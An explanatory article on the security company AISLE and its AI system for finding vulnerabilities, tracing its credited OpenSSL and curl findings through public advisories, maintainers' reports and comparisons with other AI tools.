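# AISLE's AI vulnerability discovery and its OpenSSL findings

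## The company, its system and the software it examined

AISLE is a cybersecurity company that builds an AI system to read source code, find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use to crash, mislead or take over a program) and draft repairs. It became known for its work on OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library that handles much of the internet's secure traffic. In September 2025 OpenSSL's maintainers, who review, fix and release its code, fixed three vulnerabilities that AISLE had reported, and on 27 January 2026 they fixed twelve more. AISLE attributes all fifteen discoveries to its AI. The significance of these findings depends on how the system works and what work people did alongside it, and most of the public information on both comes from AISLE.

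### OpenSSL and the difficulty of finding flaws in it

When a browser opens a secure web page, it and the server have to agree on secret keys, check the site's certificate and encrypt everything they exchange. OpenSSL is a code library that does this. Programmers build it into web servers, operating systems, mail software and networking equipment because cryptography is easy to get wrong. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* (2026), Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, cites industry estimates that OpenSSL encrypts at least two thirds of internet traffic. AISLE (2026) says in its press release on the January findings that more than 95% of IT organisations use the library. Neither figure comes with a method, so both are only rough indications of how widely OpenSSL is used.

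Because OpenSSL is so widely used, even a small flaw takes a lot of work to fix. The September 2025 fixes went into seven release branches of OpenSSL (Fort, 2025, *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*). On the same day Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, shipped patches for seven of its own releases, the oldest from 2014. Other Linux distributions also had to patch their releases.

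New flaws in OpenSSL were expected to be rare. Teams including Google's have audited the code for more than two decades and fuzzed it for millions of CPU-hours, according to Fort, in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026). Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. It works well when the inputs reach the faulty code and the flaw causes a crash. It is much less effective for code that only an unusual message format can reach, and almost useless for finding a flaw that leaks a secret while the program returns correct answers.

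Not everyone accepts that OpenSSL is such a hard target. A reader replying to Fort's January post suspected that the library is a special case, with code in poor shape for something so widely used, and passed on a remark that none of the twelve January flaws affects BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL. The two views are compatible, because OpenSSL contains a lot of old, rarely used code that can get very little scrutiny even when the library as a whole is heavily examined.

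### From private notice to public advisory

One of the September flaws, CVE-2025-9230, was in the code that handles password-encrypted messages in a format few live systems use. (A CVE is a public identifier for one confirmed vulnerability.) A byte in the message specifies the length of the enclosed key. The program skips four bytes and then copies the specified number, so it must first check that the input is at least four bytes longer than the specified length. Since late 2009, the code had subtracted four instead of adding it. Given a 16-byte input with a specified length of 14, it compared 16 with 10, accepted the message, and copied two bytes from beyond the end of the input.

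Fort dates AISLE's discovery of this flaw and the two others to between 9 and 16 August 2025. AISLE notified OpenSSL privately within hours of each detection, and its reports contained steps to reproduce the problem, an analysis of the cause and a proposed patch. The maintainers then had to confirm that the flaws were real, and the three received their CVE identifiers on 20 August. On 30 September, OpenSSL released the repaired versions and disclosed the flaws in a security advisory, a public notice that describes each flaw, rates its severity and names who reported and fixed it. Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure. The finder keeps a flaw private until a fix is ready so that attackers don't learn of it first. These three flaws stayed private for between six and eight weeks.

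The confirmation step is the most important evidence because AISLE does not control it. According to Fort, most issues reported to OpenSSL do not count as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers fix most of the rest as ordinary bugs without assigning a CVE. A CVE therefore shows that sceptical maintainers outside AISLE accepted a finding, but it gives no information about the findings they rejected.

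Fort writes in his introduction that AISLE's system proposed the fixes that OpenSSL used, but he later explains that the maintainers took only one of three patches unchanged. That was a one-line patch for CVE-2025-9232, an error in reading certain web addresses. For CVE-2025-9230, they kept the logic of AISLE's patch but rewrote it for clarity. For CVE-2025-9231, a flaw in which the time taken by a calculation could reveal a private key, they adopted AISLE's approach.

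### The company

AISLE's launch announcement of 16 October 2025 (AISLE, 2025) introduced its three founders: Ondřej Vlček, the chief executive, formerly ran the antivirus company Avast; Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer, had led security at Rapid7, Avast and the Dutch telecoms company KPN; and Fort had held research roles at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the same backgrounds for Vlček and Baloo. Deschamps (2026), in *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*, a Canadian Press report, confirms that the company was split between San Francisco and Prague.

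AISLE's founding date is slightly unclear. Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026) puts it in 2024, and Brejlová's *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize* (2026) describes a year of secret work before the 2025 launch. But Fort places the first OpenSSL tests, in late summer 2025, only six months into the research, probably because AISLE did not start out as a bug-hunting company. Baloo told the podcaster Josh Bressers in *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE* (2026) that the original plan was to speed up the repair of known vulnerabilities. She had argued against building another scanner because security chiefs already had more reported flaws than they could fix, but Fort built one anyway.

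Little is public about AISLE's funding or sale price. The launch announcement listed four individual investors, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, but did not include the amount they invested. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, completed its purchase of AISLE on 13 November 2026 and gave all three founders senior posts. Mareš (2026), in *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje*, calls it a deal in the billions without naming a currency. A billion Czech crowns is about fifty million US dollars, so the price remains very uncertain.

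Before the launch, and for some time after it, AISLE also took part in bug bounties, schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It submitted reports under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater", including its first ones on the data-transfer tool curl. Fort says the purpose of all this work is to "secure the software infrastructure of human civilization before strong AI systems become ubiquitous". He expects capable AI to make attacks cheap and wants the flaws fixed by then. AISLE also sells a code-review service, *Ship with confidence*, which it advertises as using the same AI that found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, so the company has a commercial interest in how people understand those findings.

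### How the system works

A person first chooses a project for the system to examine. AISLE chose OpenSSL partly as a test, because Fort thought no existing benchmark was hard enough and OpenSSL's maintainers could judge the results with no stake in the company's success. According to AISLE's offer to open-source projects, the system can scan an existing codebase in depth or review pull requests, which are changes that a programmer has proposed and the project has not yet accepted. In 2025, one such review caught a memory error in OpenSSL before the faulty code reached any release. AISLE has not explained how the system divides up a library as large as OpenSSL, or whether it reads everything or starts with the code that looks riskiest.

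Next, the system proposes flaws. For CVE-2025-9230, Fort mentions analysis of memory access patterns and control flow, which means working out which bytes a program touches and under what conditions. This description fits the bug, but any competent reviewer would do the same analysis, so it reveals almost nothing about how the system works.

Most candidates from a scanner of this kind will be wrong, so the quality of its results depends heavily on how they are sorted. AISLE calls this sorting triage and assigns it to separate AI agents. In marketing for Snapshot, a version that runs inside a customer's own network, AISLE claims that its analyzer and triage agents cut noise by more than 95%. That figure measures the reduction in noise and is not a false-positive rate. If a scan yields 1,000 candidates, of which ten are real, removing 95% of the false ones still leaves about fifty false alarms,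 or five for every real flaw. It is impossible to tell whether the OpenSSL work went better or worse than that without the starting numbers.

Fort says the system also tries to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, where this is needed and possible. A working exploit is much better evidence than a model flagging the code as wrong. AISLE's report on the timing flaw, CVE-2025-9231, included such a demonstration. Fort's qualification implies that some other findings went forward on reasoning alone.

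Finally, the system writes a patch and checks it. For business customers, AISLE described testing each fix against an "AI twin", a continuously updated model of the customer's software, to see whether the fix would break anything else. AISLE has not said it used this feature for OpenSSL, where the maintainers did their own checking.

The system has also changed since it produced the January findings. A reader of the January post who works on formal verification (mathematical proof that code behaves as intended) was surprised that AISLE seemed to have managed without it. Fort replied that none of the twelve findings had involved formal methods, that AISLE had added some later, and that the findings reflect the system as of about mid-autumn 2025. Product pages from 2026 therefore describe a later version, and the advertising's phrase "the same AI" is only loosely true.

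### Nano-analyzer

AISLE has published one piece of working code that gives a partial view of its method, a single-file Python scanner called *Nano-analyzer*, which the company labels a research prototype. The scanner passes source code through a large language model in three stages. According to SourcePulse's *nano-analyzer*, a summary of the code repository, the model first writes a security briefing on each source file, covering the file's purpose, how data moves through it, and what memory buffers it uses. The model then uses that briefing to examine the code one function at a time. An automated triage stage sorts the results.

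The briefing makes sense because whether a line of code is dangerous often depends on facts from elsewhere, such as how large a buffer is or whether an attacker can influence a length. A model given only one function would lack those facts, so it would flag some safe code and miss some dangerous code.

Nano-analyzer does less than the commercial product. It stops at triage, whereas the full system goes on to produce exploits and to write and check patches. Snapshot can use a model the customer chooses or models AISLE has tuned for security work, and AISLE's other products deliver findings and fixes as comments on pull requests. AISLE warns that nano-analyzer is biased towards memory errors in C and C++ and will produce false positives. There is no evidence that it produced any of the OpenSSL findings. At most, it makes AISLE's findings of memory errors in C easier to believe, which include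 CVE-2025-9230 and CVE-2025-9232 but not the timing flaw.

A reader of the January post raised the possibility that the system had learned of that flaw from developers' written comments rather than from the code. According to Fort, the system reasoned about the arithmetic and the hardware. He published no record of that reasoning, so outsiders can't check which explanation is correct.

### What AISLE has not disclosed

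The largest gap is that AISLE has not named the language model or models behind the OpenSSL findings. A reader asked Fort which AI he had used and got no answer in the discussion. In later writing, AISLE emphasizes small models that run on a customer's own machines, but this does not show what it ran in 2025.

Some web pages say that AISLE used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. AISLE does not say this, and the dates suggest otherwise. AISLE began reporting flaws to OpenSSL in August 2025 and reported the twelve during the following autumn and winter. OpenSSL published the fixes on 27 January 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February and announced that the model had helped to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in other software. Companies sometimes get models before the public does, so the dates alone can't rule out early access. But Fort, writing in the week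 of the Opus release, treated the Opus results as Anthropic's separate work and presented AISLE's earlier findings as an independent sample. The confusion probably arose because the two announcements came close together.

AISLE has not published its computing costs either, or the number of candidates that its system or staff rejected before the reports went out, which limits what anyone can conclude about efficiency. Fifteen accepted flaws from twenty candidates would be remarkable. If specialists had to sift through twenty thousand candidates to find those fifteen, the work would still have made OpenSSL safer, but others would find it harder to repeat cheaply.

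### How autonomous is "autonomous"?

AISLE often uses the word "autonomous". In its technical account of the January findings, it credits an "autonomous analyzer" with all twelve and thanks four people, Fort, Petr Šimeček, Tomas Dulka and Luigino Camastra, for contributing to the discoveries. In the press release, Fort says that AI discovered the flaws and "our research team" validated them.

He describes the system's autonomy most carefully in the January post. He writes that people choose the targets and oversee and improve the system as "high-level pilots", but do not look for the vulnerabilities. On high-profile projects they also review the fixes and disclosures by hand, which he says rarely changes anything. By this account, "autonomous" covers the steps from the scan to the draft patch, but not the choice of OpenSSL, AISLE's final check, or the maintainers' later work, which AISLE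 calls essential.

The timing gives the claim some support. If AISLE sent its August reports within hours of detection, complete with reproduction steps and patches, its staff had little time to do the hard analysis themselves. This assumes that "detection" means the moment the system first flagged a possible vulnerability. If it means the moment someone at AISLE was convinced the vulnerability was real, staff could have spent any amount of time on the analysis before then.

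Piloting is harder to assess, because improving a system while it works on a target can mean making small adjustments or steering it towards places where an expert already expects bugs. A reader with an academic background raised this with Fort, noting that designers of bug-finding tools often have a good idea in advance of what their tools will find, and asked which results had surprised him. The findings range from copying errors to a timing leak, which makes it unlikely that AISLE built the system around one suspected type of bug. Their variety does not show how often a person intervened. Logs of the runs would show this, but AISLE has not released any.

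## What OpenSSL's advisories record

OpenSSL's security advisories are the best outside check on AISLE's account. In them, OpenSSL names the person who reported each flaw, usually with an employer and a date, and the people who wrote the fix. It credits Stanislav Fort of Aisle Research with reporting the most serious of AISLE's findings on 14 December 2025, and Igor Ustinov with developing the fix.

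A credit line is strong evidence that the flaw was real and that the named person reported it, since OpenSSL's developers had to understand the flaw before they could accept a fix. It is very weak evidence of how the person found it. None of AISLE's credit lines mentions AI, and someone who had found the same flaw by reading the code without AI would have been credited in the same words. The lines also don't show how much of the work people did or how many mistaken reports AISLE sent.

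### The count up to August 2026

Six advisories from 30 September 2025 to 25 August 2026 cover fifty CVEs, of which twenty-two credit AISLE.

| Advisory | CVEs | Crediting AISLE | Credit shared with others | Severity of AISLE's flaws | Fixes AISLE helped write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low | 3 |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 5 |
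| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 Low | 2 |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 Moderate, 1 Low | 1 |
| 5 August 2026 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 25 August 2026 | 9 | 0 | – | – | – |

AISLE is credited for all fifteen flaws in the first two advisories and for seven of the thirty-five in the next four. At least one other flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-2673, is not in these six advisories. AhnLab's *OpenSSL Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-2673)* describes it as an error in how two computers negotiate a key exchange.

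OpenSSL (2025) credits Fort with reporting all three September 2025 flaws and with writing or co-writing all three fixes. The maintainers used only one of those patches unchanged, so a credit for a fix can evidently cover anything from a finished patch to an approach that someone else rewrote. For the timing flaw, CVE-2025-9231, OpenSSL adds that Fort measured the timing differences but did not try to recover a key over a network.

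The count of credits stops at 25 August 2026. OpenSSL disclosed another thirty flaws between then and 1 December, and AISLE may have found some of them. *OpenSSLの脆弱性* (面, 2026), a post on a Japanese security blog, lists fourteen flaws in the late September release, with one rated High, one Moderate and twelve Low. The High-severity flaw could leak memory contents from programs that use DTLS, a form of encryption common in live audio and video, according to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026).

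Twelve more followed in three weekly batches in November, all rated Low. On 1 December, OpenSSL released fixes for these and for four new flaws, three of them rated Moderate. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a French government notice, describe the December flaws without naming the finders. The only name available for the November flaws is Alex Gaynor of Anthropic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that Gaynor reported CVE-2026-121482, a flaw that could tie up a processor, on 19 October.

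### Twelve of twelve

AISLE's best-known claim, that it found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL fixed on 27 January 2026, is correct. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, credits at least one AISLE researcher with each of them. This advisory corrected an earlier version that had left out two of the twelve.

At least one of the flaws AISLE reported was also found independently by another researcher. Fort reported CVE-2025-11187 on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, of Metadust, reported it on 14 October. Fort and his colleague Petr Šimeček sent a follow-up in November. The flaw is in code that reads PKCS#12 files, which usually hold private keys. OpenSSL took a key length from the file without checking it, so a malicious file could make the program write past the end of a 64-byte block of memory. OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate because programs rarely accept PKCS#12 files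 from untrusted sources.

Four of the twelve flaws, including CVE-2025-11187, let a program write outside the memory it has set aside. Five make a program crash when it tries to follow an invalid memory address. One lets an attacker make a server or client set aside up to about 22 MiB of memory per connection. The last two are cryptographic failures that leave part of a message or file unprotected. Ten of the twelve have a Low rating. OpenSSL's policy, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, reserves that rating for flaws that affect only command-line tools, that interrupt service only in clients or little-used protocols, or that an attacker could exploit only if several unlikely conditions held at once.

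Although AISLE's system drafts repairs, OpenSSL's own developers wrote most of the twelve fixes in January, including those for the most serious flaws, rated High and Moderate. AISLE's researchers wrote four and co-wrote another with Neil Horman. Other developers wrote the remaining seven.

"Twelve of twelve" is AISLE's share of the flaws that OpenSSL disclosed on one day. It does not show how many flaws the system missed, but later advisories give some indication. In June, OpenSSL fixed a High-rated flaw, CVE-2026-45447, that affected every supported version back to 1.0.2, so it must have been in the code throughout AISLE's search in autumn 2025. The flaw was in the function that checks signatures on messages in PKCS#7, an older format. AISLE had found a Low-rated flaw in the same signature-checking process and reported it on 8 January.

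### CVE-2025-15467

The only flaw rated High in January was in code that reads encrypted messages in the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format used in secure email. Some CMS messages use authenticated encryption, which hides the content and adds a tag for detecting changes. The sender includes an initialization vector, a value that changes from message to message so that identical texts do not produce identical ciphertexts. The recipient's program must read this value before it can decrypt the message.

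OpenSSL copied the initialization vector into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it would fit, so an oversized value overwrote the adjacent memory. This buffer overflow happened on the stack, which holds the running function's working data and the address where the program resumes when the function finishes. Overwriting the stack usually crashes the program, but in the worst case it lets an attacker control what the program does next, which is called remote code execution.

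The flaw is serious because the program copies the initialization vector before it authenticates the message. It needs the vector to check the tag, so the overflow happens before it can recognise a forged message, and the attacker needs no valid key. OpenSSL describes code execution only as a possibility, because it depends on the platform and the compiler's protections. The flaw matters only for software that reads CMS or PKCS#7 messages from untrusted senders, such as a mail system that handles encrypted email. OpenSSL released the fix 44 days after Fort's report and corrected part of its description of the flaw in February 2026.

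Many organisations rate vulnerabilities on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 that is separate from OpenSSL's own rating. BeyondMachines' *OpenSSL Patches 12 Vulnerabilities Including One Critical RCE* gives CVE-2025-15467 a score of 9.8, whereas ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12832-1* (2026), a notice from a Linux distributor, gives 8.8. The difference almost certainly comes from disagreement over whether a person has to do something, such as open a message, for the attack to work.

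ALT Linux's score assumes that the attack needs a person's help. CVSS adds a number for the potential damage, about 5.87 under ALT Linux's assumptions, to a number for how easy the attack is. The second number is about 2.84 if the attack needs a person's help and 3.89 if it does not. Rounded up, the totals are 8.8 and 9.8. Either can be reasonable, since a mail gateway may process messages with nobody present while a desktop program may wait for a click. CVSS labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical", which is why some headlines use that word for a flaw that OpenSSL rated one level lower, at High.

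Some accounts date this flaw to 1998, the year the OpenSSL project began. That is wrong. Versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 do not have it, and it appears first in the 3.0 branch, which OpenSSL released in 2021. Only three of the January flaws also affect 1.0.2, a branch from 2015, so they are the only ones that could be anything like that old:

- CVE-2025-68160, a memory error in a filter that handles output line by line.
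- CVE-2025-69421, a crash on reading a malformed PKCS#12 file.
- CVE-2026-22796, the flaw in checking PKCS#7 signatures.

The advisory gives no more exact dates for the three bugs that may have survived for decades. All three are rated Low severity, and AISLE's most dangerous January finding was fairly recent.

### A Low-rated flaw for comparison

The day before he reported CVE-2025-15467, Fort reported a very different flaw, CVE-2025-15469, in "openssl dgst", a command-line tool for signing files and checking their signatures. Some signing methods, including the popular Ed25519, need the whole file at once. For these, the tool kept only the first 16 MB, ignored the rest and reported success.

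If someone signs a 20 MB file this way, the signature covers only the first 16 MB. An attacker could change the last 4 MB, and the signature would still pass if the recipient checked it with the same faulty command. A program that checks the full file through OpenSSL's library would reject the signature. The flaw affects only versions 3.5 and 3.6, and it does not let anyone take over a machine.

Yet the signing tool flaw is arguably the more interesting of the two finds. A buffer overflow tends to crash a program, so a fuzzer that produced the right kind of message would probably have found it. The signing tool didn't crash or report an error. Finding its flaw required noticing that the code did less than the documentation described. It is unclear from the credit line whether AISLE's system worked that out alone, but a tool that looks only for crashes would be unlikely to find it.

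### Who found the later flaws

By April, many others were also reporting flaws in OpenSSL. OpenSSL (2026) lists seven flaws in its advisory of 7 April. Simo Sorce of Red Hat reported the only one rated above Low, which could send leftover memory contents to another party. AISLE is credited for five of the other six. It reported three of these in early January, before anyone else. Gaynor independently reported one of the three, an error in code for certain recent processors, two months later.

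AISLE was much slower to report the other two. Both cause a crash when an encrypted message leaves out an optional field. For one, CVE-2026-28389, OpenSSL lists six separate reports between 13 February and 30 March, the last from AISLE's Joshua Rogers. The others came from a security firm, two people with no listed employer, a researcher at Seoul National University, and a team at the Chinese company Tencent.

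The 9 June advisory was the largest of the six, with eighteen flaws. OpenSSL (2026) credits Gaynor with reporting seven of them, all on 16 or 17 April. He was the only reporter of five. One of those five, CVE-2026-45445, caused OpenSSL to ignore a value that should have made each encryption different, so an application that used an unusual combination of functions would lose confidentiality. Gaynor also helped write two of the fixes.

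Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io reported the High-rated flaw in June, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". AISLE's two credits are for a Moderate-rated flaw, which Guido Vranken reported nine days after someone at the University of Illinois did, and a Low-rated flaw, which only Rogers reported.

AISLE has no credits in the August advisories. OpenSSL (2026) credits two independent researchers with finding the single flaw disclosed on 5 August. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]* lists nine more. It credits four of these to the security firm Trail of Bits, whose researcher Filipe Casal worked "in collaboration with OpenAI" on two of them. Other finders include Amazon Web Services, Red Hat and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Bhabani Sankar Das, who has no listed employer, was among the most productive finders of the summer, with credit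 for six flaws across the June and August advisories, more than AISLE has in the same period.

These credits are not detailed enough for ranking AI systems. The entries for Duong and Casal name an AI model or an AI company but do not explain what the collaboration involved. Gaynor's entries give only his employer. He may well have used Claude, Anthropic's model, but his credit lines are no better evidence of that than AISLE's are that it used its own system. Das and the university researchers may also have used AI.

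### Why AISLE's share fell

AISLE's share fell partly because more people were looking for flaws. In January, only one person outside AISLE had found any of the twelve flaws. By spring, several people were reporting the same flaw within weeks of each other, and the total number of flaws had risen. AISLE's share would have fallen even if it had kept up its earlier pace.

AISLE's credits then fell from twelve to five to two to none, and competition alone does not explain the drop very well. OpenSSL often credits people who independently report a flaw after someone else, as it did for Rogers, who was sixth to report one. If AISLE's system had still been finding the same flaws as everyone else, AISLE should have received more of these shared credits. It could have missed some because it found the flaws only after the fixes were public, but probably not all.

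Another possibility is that AISLE had used up the flaws its system was able to find. The trouble with this explanation is that other people later found flaws that closely resemble AISLE's own:

- AISLE found that OpenSSL did not check the length of the initialization vector in one type of CMS message. In June, OpenSSL fixed a Moderate flaw in which it did not properly check two other fields in the same type of message.
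- AISLE found that OpenSSL accepted keys that were too long in certain PKCS#12 files. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat later found that it also accepted keys that were far too short.
- Luigino Camastra of AISLE reported three January flaws in which OpenSSL used a piece of data without checking what type it was. The August advisory has another case of the same mistake, in code for managing certificates, which AISLE had not reported.

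These flaws were already in versions of OpenSSL that existed in autumn 2025. Either the system examined the affected code and missed them, or AISLE never ran it on that code. Either way, OpenSSL still contained flaws of roughly the kind that the system could find. Each further search may still have been finding fewer new flaws for the same cost.

The dates of AISLE's reports suggest that it moved its effort elsewhere. AISLE had made eighteen of its twenty-two credited reports by 8 January 2026, before OpenSSL published the January fixes. The other four date from 26 to 30 March, and other people had already reported three of those flaws. The August advisories list no later reports from AISLE. This looks more like an intensive search that ended in early January, followed by a brief return in the spring, than continuous scanning that gradually ran out of flaws. Continuous scanning would probably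 have produced reports spread more evenly over time.

AISLE may also have kept reviewing proposed changes to OpenSSL. This work earns no credits, because an error caught before a release never becomes a CVE, so the advisories cannot show how much of it AISLE did. Still, based on the available dates, a change in where AISLE was searching and the arrival of many new searchers explain the decline better than a loss of ability in its system.

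## What the maintainers of OpenSSL and curl report

The people who received AISLE's reports can describe what the advisories leave out, such as how clear the reports were and how much work they caused. OpenSSL's comments are brief, but the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool that AISLE also examined, have said much more.

### OpenSSL

In January 2026 Tomas Mraz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, praised AISLE for the quality of its reports and for cooperating with his colleagues as they fixed the flaws. Fort quoted the statement in his January post. AISLE had good reason to publicise it, but Mraz had no obvious reason to give praise he didn't mean. His statement is too general to show how many reports OpenSSL rejected or how long it took to check the rest.

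Mraz (2026), *Re: OpenSSL Security Advisory*, is a reply on a public security mailing list to Demi Marie Obenour, a reader who doubted some of the lower severity ratings. One Low-rated flaw, CVE-2025-69419, lets an attacker write a single zero byte just before a block of memory. Obenour pointed out that attackers had exploited one-byte errors before. Mraz replied that this one gave an attacker much less freedom than the earlier example, and kept the rating.

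OpenSSL had to correct its description of the most serious January flaw, CVE-2025-15467, the overflow in reading encrypted CMS messages. The first advisory listed only AuthEnvelopedData, the message type designed for authenticated encryption. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix, a German embedded-Linux company, reported that ordinary EnvelopedData messages could also trigger the overflow. OpenSSL published the correction on 25 February in *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing (CVE-2025-15467)* (2026).

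For four weeks, a company whose software accepted only ordinary EnvelopedData messages could have read the advisory, decided it was unaffected and put off updating. The list of repaired versions stayed the same, so anyone who had installed the January release already had the fix. AISLE's private report may have had the same gap, in which case OpenSSL's reviewers missed it.

### curl and the end of its bug bounty

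Programmers build curl's library, libcurl, into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In May 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated the number of installations at more than twenty billion. He is the only person who works on curl full-time, according to AISLE, and volunteers do much of the remaining work.

curl's bug bounty began in 2019. By 2025 people hoping for a payment were sending in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, which Stenberg calls "AI slop". LWN, a Linux news site, describes what he tried. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could simply open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that the programme would stop on 31 January.

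AISLE's findings arrived during the same period, and Stenberg welcomed them. By mid-October 2025 his team had worked through 809 possible problems from AISLE and ZeroPath, another AI scanner. About 15% were real, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, one of his weekly emails. The maintainers had to read all of this first wave to find those. The 15% covers both companies' tools and every kind of bug, so AISLE's own rate may have been quite different.

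curl kept receiving both useful reports and slop. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that two of that week's six new reports were clearly slop, while people using AI tools had reported all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication. AISLE counts five CVEs and 24 code changes from its work on curl before the bounty closed.

Reports dropped substantially after curl stopped paying for them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, suspected that changing the reporting site at the same time had also discouraged people from reporting. He reversed that change on 1 March but did not bring back the payments. The number of reports soon rose again, and this time most described real problems. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates this "high quality chaos" to around March.

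### Mythos in May, AISLE in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public straight away. Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up but never got to use the model himself. Someone else ran it on curl and sent him a report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, with a Low rating. Of the other four, three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos had been mostly marketing. He saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools.

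This comparison was unfair to Mythos, partly because, as Stenberg himself said, the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. A reader also asked whether Mythos would have found more with further runs or better prompts. The report describes a guided analysis in which several AI agents read files in parallel and the main session rechecked every candidate. But this was still a single scan, which is a poor test of what a model can do, and Stenberg did not know what it had cost.

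curl's next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 CVEs, then a record. AISLE had reported six of them, as Stenberg (2026) confirmed in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. One, CVE-2026-8932, had been in curl since March 2001. To save time, libcurl reuses connections that are already open. It could do so even after a program had switched to a different client certificate, which identifies the program to the server, so a request could go out under the wrong identity. Mythos had apparently missed this flaw in May, but AISLE's own search in autumn 2025 had apparently missed it too.

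AISLE (2026) reports that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one CVE each in that release. The effort behind these numbers varied widely. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent one week on curl and reported 22 issues, of which curl confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE had been working on curl, on and off, since the previous autumn.

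### "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29"

By mid-August curl had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and few new reports were coming in (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* and the emails that followed). On 24 August Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its system on curl, and the next day Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Fort (2026) reproduces both posts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

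The 29 were reports. Like OpenSSL's security team, curl's assigns CVEs only to reports it accepts as vulnerabilities, so there can be far fewer CVEs than reports. In November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

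On 2 September curl published ten CVEs. Six were AISLE's, all rated Low, and Fort called the result "six to zero".

AISLE says that one of the other 23 reports was a false positive and the rest were valid, low-level bugs. But curl's team had stopped assessing reports a few days before the release. On 5 September it still had a long queue of reports, mostly from AISLE, and already knew that some of them described true vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. Some of the 23 may therefore have become CVEs in October, but neither AISLE nor Stenberg traces the reports individually.

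The dates are another reason that dividing six by 29 does not give a reliable success rate. Fort writes that AISLE reported three of the six CVEs on 24 August and the other three on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had posted his count. Unless AISLE submitted the later three twice, they were not among the original 29.

August was a better test than May in some ways. The other tools had gone first, so AISLE had to find what they had missed. Stenberg had also published the other tools' count of zero before AISLE reported anything, so AISLE could not have chosen a weak result for comparison afterwards. But AISLE would probably not have written a blog post about a search that found nothing.

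The conditions were still unequal. curl's developers routinely use Codex Security and ZeroPath and fix what they find, so an empty list from these tools meant that they had found nothing new. AISLE used a system it had recently improved. Neither Stenberg nor Fort gives the settings, computing time or exact code version for each tool.

Stenberg's testimony is good evidence that AISLE gave curl something useful that its other tools, as curl used them, had not. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux releases, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing in Linux. Neither man ran a controlled trial, so their experience cannot show whether AISLE's system would beat Mythos with the same budget and equally skilled operators.

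### The October release

Stenberg then asked AISLE for a full security review, according to AISLE (2026). The next release, on 14 October, contained 24 CVEs, and AISLE attributes 18 of them to this review. Over three releases, AISLE had accounted for 30 of curl's 52 CVEs. The five from its first months on curl bring its total to 35, which matches Stenberg's figure.

He writes that no other person or group has found as many in curl, and that his experience of working with AISLE has been entirely positive. He credits its "team of skilled humans" as well as its tools. Because he received the combined work of both, his praise is weaker evidence for the system's autonomy.

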